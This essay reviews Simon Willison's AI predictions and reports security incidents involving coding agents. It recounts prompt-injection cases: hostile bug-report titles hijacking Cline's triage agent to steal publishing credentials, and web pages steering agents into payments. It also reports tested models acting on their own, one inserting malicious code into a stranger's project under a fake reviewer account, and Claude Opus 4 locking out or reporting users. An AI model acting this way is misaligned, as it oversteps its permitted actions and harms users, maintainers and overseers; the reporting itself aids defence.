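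A real attack followed within months. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, had Claude sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use text in a report's title to take control of the sorting agent. That agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared stored files with the process that did, and an attacker could use those files to steal them. Khan warned Cline, which was slow to act, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered release. The release did nothing worse than install another agent, OpenClaw. Willison described the case in March 2026. It also shows a weakness of sandboxes, because keeping the credentials away from the agent did not protect them.

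In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that hid instructions for AI agents in web pages. One used fake software documentation to get coding agents to buy a worthless $3 licence, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler tried the pages on 26 models and four made the payment. The test measured how susceptible the models were, not how many people lost money. The licence scam falls outside the lethal trifecta because it takes money without needing private data. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

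Some of the year's other failures are easy to mistake for prompt injection. Hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the hackers hid no instructions and Meta had given the chatbot far too much authority. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review in November, with no attacker involved. The assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead.

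### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against outside systems. These cases mainly concern how the models were isolated and how they behaved. Some began with a misconfigured test environment, but the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

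The institute found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 test attempts. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. Nobody had injected instructions into Mythos 5, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have helped, but restricting its network access would have.

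The review's section on "the year of the snitch" covers an earlier example of a model acting on its own. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card, which describes its tests of the model, that Claude Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action against its users, such as locking them out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. This happened in test scenarios where the users were doing something seriously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and its standing instructions included something like "take initiative".

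Some people complained that Anthropic had made the model too ethical. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, a benchmark of how readily different models report their users, and found that almost all of them do, which makes it hard to blame anything peculiar to Anthropic's training. But the result depended on a prompt that told the models to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow their conscience even against routine procedures. Willison calls this prompt the key to making the benchmark work and, like Anthropic before him, recommends leaving such text out of one's own instructions. An agent with ordinary instructions might report its user far less often, or never.

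## Willison's predictions compared with what happened

At the end of 2024 Willison expected little from agents. He wrote in his review of that year that they "still haven't really happened yet". He blamed the gullibility of language models, because a travel agent, a digital assistant or even a research tool is not much good if it can't tell truth from fiction. His example was Google Search, which had just described a nonexistent film called "Encanto 2" by summarising an imagined listing on a fan fiction wiki. He was beginning to think that the most popular idea of an agent depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job a person can.

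He also doubted that many people needed the most expensive reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced a new reasoning model, o3, which achieved an impressive score on the ARC-AGI benchmark, probably using more than $1 million of computing time. Willison wrote that few people had problems worth that much, and that he certainly didn't. Taken literally, his doubt still seems reasonable, but ordinary programmers proved willing to pay for more reasoning than it suggested. A year later he considered $200 a month a substantial discount, because coding agents use so much computation. He was more accurate about the spread of reasoning models. He wrote that he would be very surprised if Anthropic and Meta were not working on them, and by his account every notable lab released at least one in 2025.

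### The prediction about agents

Every January, guests on the technology podcast Oxide and Friends predict what will happen in one, three and six years. On 6 January 2025 Willison predicted on the show that agents would be "a complete flop". He described a demonstration in which Claude operated a desktop computer. A friend of his had made a web page with instructions to download and run a program. Claude followed them, and the program, which was malware, added the computer to a botnet.

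The written version of Willison's prediction, headed "Agents fail to happen, again", is in *predictions*, a collection of posts on his blog (Willison, 2026). He defined an agent as an assistant that acts semi-autonomously in the world on its user's behalf, for instance by booking flights. He called this the travel agent definition and admitted that he had picked one he could predict would not come true. Under the next heading, he made an exception for "code and research assistants", which he believed in because they already worked. OpenAI's Code Interpreter had been writing, running and correcting Python since 2023, and Google's Deep Research had found him a survey that ranked his local harbour second among the West Coast's big pelican roosts.

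Willison graded this prediction half right in the review, naming coding and search as the breakout categories for agents, but he did not mention that he had exempted both from the prediction in January. His "search" category was largely the same as the research assistants he had exempted, since his main example was again Deep Research. His original prediction therefore did better than his summary suggests.

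The January text was less accurate about scale, because Willison did not anticipate in it that coding agents would become, in his words, "a much bigger deal" than research agents. He expected research assistants to get much better, but said little more about coding assistants than that the pattern still worked.

His later verdicts vary. On 6 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that with hindsight he "did very badly". On Oxide and Friends that afternoon, he felt "pretty good" about the agent prediction. He said he had been wrong that 2025 would not be the year of agents, but had "nailed" the difference between agents that replace people and agents for coding and research. The harsher verdict may cover all his predictions of January 2025. His biggest miss, by his own account, was the prediction that a film made with some help from generative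 AI would win an Oscar within six years. He then learned that *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which had already won seven Oscars, had used such a tool to edit a scene.

Most of the disagreement about the agent prediction is over what "agent" means. Willison was right under the definition he wrote down, the travel agent one. At the end of 2025 he still found browser agents slow, and they often missed what they tried to click on. When Anthropic let an agent run a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded it to order PlayStations and a fish, and used forged board minutes to overthrow its chief executive. Under the tools-in-a-loop definition, his headline was wrong, and the text is right only because of the exemption.

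Willison made the boundary less clear on the 2026 podcast by arguing that Claude Code is a general-purpose agent, since it can automate anything that a command line can do. If so, the exemption for coding assistants covered far more than he had in mind. He also said that coding agents had succeeded, although nobody had solved gullibility, because programmers keep old versions of their code and can undo an agent's mistakes, whereas a traveller may not be able to undo a payment. This is a better explanation of which agents would succeed than gullibility alone, but he gave it only after coding agents had succeeded.

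### The one-year predictions for 2026

*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) makes three one-year predictions about LLMs and one about the breeding season of a New Zealand parrot. Willison reviewed them in his September talk and called the LLM predictions "pretty unambitious". The one-year period ends in a month.

| Prediction of January 2026 | Willison's verdict in September | Evidence by December |
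|---|---|---|
| It will become undeniable that LLMs write good code | "I think we're there now" | Stronger models since June, though Willison argues mainly from his own use |
| "We're finally going to solve sandboxing" | People are at least putting a lot of effort into it | Data leaked despite restrictions at Claude Cowork and Cline |
| A "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security | The exact disaster "hasn't really played out" | One real attack on Cline and several incidents in tests, but no known large loss |

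The prediction about code was the safest. Willison called it "a gimme" on the podcast and said he could have made the same claim about the present. By January he was typing only a single-digit percentage of his code by hand. But the prediction combines two claims, that LLMs' code is not all junk and that a decent programmer would no longer be likely to write something better. The first is easy to accept, but his own experience can't establish the second, which requires a comparison with good programmers' work. Whether something is "undeniable" also depends on people's opinions, so the way to test that part would be to ask programmers who doubted LLMs a year ago.

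In January, Willison said that he never again wanted to run other people's code outside a sandbox. He thought sandboxing technology was nearly ready and mainly needed to become easier to use. By that standard, the prediction has not come true. At the September conference, he counted about 40 of the 277 sessions (14%) as touching on sandboxes or agent security. That many sessions show that people are working on the problem, but also suggest that it is still open.

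Willison explained on the podcast that the Challenger disaster he predicted would be a large loss of property, money or data, not loss of life. The worst case would be a prompt injection that spreads as a worm. It would infect a programmer's computer, add itself to the software packages the programmer can publish, and so reach everyone who installs them. The tampered release of Cline resembled one step of this but did little damage. In September he specified that attackers would have to hijack coding agents and cause economic harm. That definition excludes the models that attacked outside systems during tests, because nobody had hijacked them. Those cases might count under the January heading alone, though they did too little harm to compare with Challenger.

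Willison admits that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it never comes. On the podcast he said he had been doing this for two and a half years, which makes about five misses. If the chance of such an attack in any half-year were one in five, five quiet half-years in a row would still happen about a third of the time, compared with 3% of the time if the chance were one in two. His record is therefore evidence against expecting the attack in any particular half-year, but the risk could still be serious. If the attack does come, he will deserve little credit for timing because he has predicted it so often.

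Outside security, when Willison has been wrong recently, he has tended to underestimate the models. In his September talk he reassured the audience that designing a fun game still took a human. In October he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun". He wrote in November that the model had spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and had succeeded.

### Browsers and the predictions not yet due

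In January 2026 Willison also predicted that within three years someone would build a full web browser mostly with AI, and that nobody would be surprised. He chose a browser because it is among the most complicated software projects he can imagine, but has enormous conformance suites that an agent can test its code against.

Two projects made him revise this by 27 January. The makers of Cursor had used thousands of agents in parallel to produce FastRender, a browser of about 1.6 million lines. A programmer known as embedding-shapes, infuriated by the hype, spent three days directing a single Codex agent and produced a working renderer in 20,000 lines. Willison had thought a browser would need many agents and millions of lines. He tried the smaller renderer on his own blog, and it displayed everything correctly except for one missing image.

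He then changed the prediction to a "production-grade" browser built by a small team with AI assistance. This is mostly a harder target, because a browser for daily use must be secure and cope with badly written sites as well as display pages. But it is easier in one respect, because "AI assistance" could cover a team that wrote most of the code itself, whereas the original prediction required AI to do most of the coding.

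Willison's other long-range predictions fall due between 2028 and 2032.

| Due | Prediction |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | A Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting done with some help from LLMs |
| January 2028 | Most information professionals use LLMs in their daily work, and nobody finds this surprising |
| January 2028 | Privacy laws with "sharper teeth" in US states or internationally |
| January 2029 | A production-grade browser built by a small team with AI assistance |
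| January 2029 | A clear answer on whether cheap code has made programmers more or less valuable |
| January 2031 | Really great art made with generative AI |
| January 2031 | Mass civil unrest and a very bad economy, if AGI has arrived |
| January 2032 | Nobody earns a living just by typing code |

The Pulitzer prediction is the easiest to check, if the winners disclose what they used. Two winners in 2024 had already disclosed using AI, but Willison thought both had used older kinds of machine learning. The prediction of unrest will go untested if AGI does not arrive by 2031. The prediction about programmers' value concerns the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises when the resource becomes cheaper. Willison hopes that demand for software will grow this way, but he predicted only that we will know by 2029 whether it does, so the prediction can come true whether or not demand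 grows.

### Two guesses in the review

Willison suggested in the review that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) might be a "one-year wonder". Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to tools. It became hugely popular in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral added support for it within eight days in May. Willison argued that a coding agent with a command line can do nearly everything MCP offers, and he had hardly used MCP since he started using Claude Code.

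MCP has lasted longer than Willison guessed it would. On 28 July 2026 its maintainers published its biggest revision since launch. Previously an agent had to open a session with a server, get an identifier, and send it with its request to use a tool, so the server had to keep track of every session. Now the agent sends everything in a single request. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) reported building three pieces of MCP software that week. One lets a model only list the databases on a Datasette site, look up their structure and run read-only queries.

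He changed his mind largely because of that restriction. He wrote that a command line with internet access is "fraught with risk" and needs a strong model to run it, while MCP tools are easier to audit and control. In *Comment*, a September reply on Hacker News to an article that called MCP a bad idea, Willison (2026) still conceded that a full terminal agent with unrestricted internet access has almost no use for MCP. Developers who want something safer can use it to control which services an agent reaches, keep passwords away from the agent and log what it does. His reasoning in the review was therefore sound for agents like Claude Code, but he was wrong to generalise from them. He may still be right about the weaker claim that enthusiasm for MCP peaked in 2025.

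Willison's other guess was that a 2026 open-weight model might be able to run a coding agent on his next laptop, because the machine would have at least 128 gigabytes of memory. At the end of 2025, he had not found a local model that used a command line reliably enough for him to trust it with a coding agent.

Some programmers were doing this by June, and with less memory. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 on a 2022 Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory to split a script into modules and write unit tests. Boykis's personal impression was that it had about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the best hosted models. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) recommended a model from Alibaba for coding on a MacBook, though it made the machine uncomfortably hot. In November, Meswani (2026) announced in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device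 with Foundry Local* that Microsoft's software for running local models now supported agentic coding.

Willison got his 128-gigabyte laptop and tried Qwen 3.8 27B on it in August. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle at its default setting, and that about 87% of the text it generated was reasoning. The version he ran takes up only 17 gigabytes, which suggests that better small models, more than extra memory, made local coding agents practical.

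Local models still have problems with reliability and speed. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, runs Qwen models in a small software business on a workstation graphics card that paid for itself within three months. Ellis still does not trust them unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up, especially when users compress them to fit consumer hardware. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton, who is developing a rival tool designed for local models, tested nine coding agents with such models. Users may wait minutes for a first response, nasutton found, because most of the agents were not designed for local models. A 2026 model can therefore run a coding agent on a laptop, as Willison guessed, but his test was whether he would trust it to, and his pelican drawing does not settle whether he would.

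### What limits the scoring

Willison gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how wrong he was when a prediction failed. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that of the three LLM predictions for 2026, only the one about code comes true. A forecaster who gave each a 90% chance would score 0.54, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. A forecaster who gave each a 40% chance would score 0.23, slightly better than 0.25. Willison's predictions are compatible with either forecast, since he only hinted at his confidence, such as by calling the prediction about code a gimme and describing his confidence in January 2025 as almost non-existent.

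The predictions are also hard to judge because the verdict depends on how "solve", "good code" and "agent" are defined. The podcast's hosts told Willison in 2025 that accuracy was not the goal, which relieved him. He did not offer the predictions as a measure of his judgement, so it would be unfair to treat them as one.

Willison also judges his own predictions and, to some extent, decides which of them count. On the 2026 podcast he recalled predicting a big prompt injection attack the year before, but that is not among the predictions he published in January 2025. The list in his September talk includes a joke that the Pope would weigh in on the economics of LLMs, which he had checked off in May but had not published in January. He does not seem to judge himself too generously, since his verdicts on the agent prediction, in the review and in his January post, are harsher than its wording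 deserves.

An outside judge would not necessarily grade the same wording any better. Adam Leventhal, one of the podcast's hosts, had ChatGPT grade the predictions for 2025. It ranked Willison and the other host, Bryan Cantrill, first, though neither host thought Cantrill deserved it.
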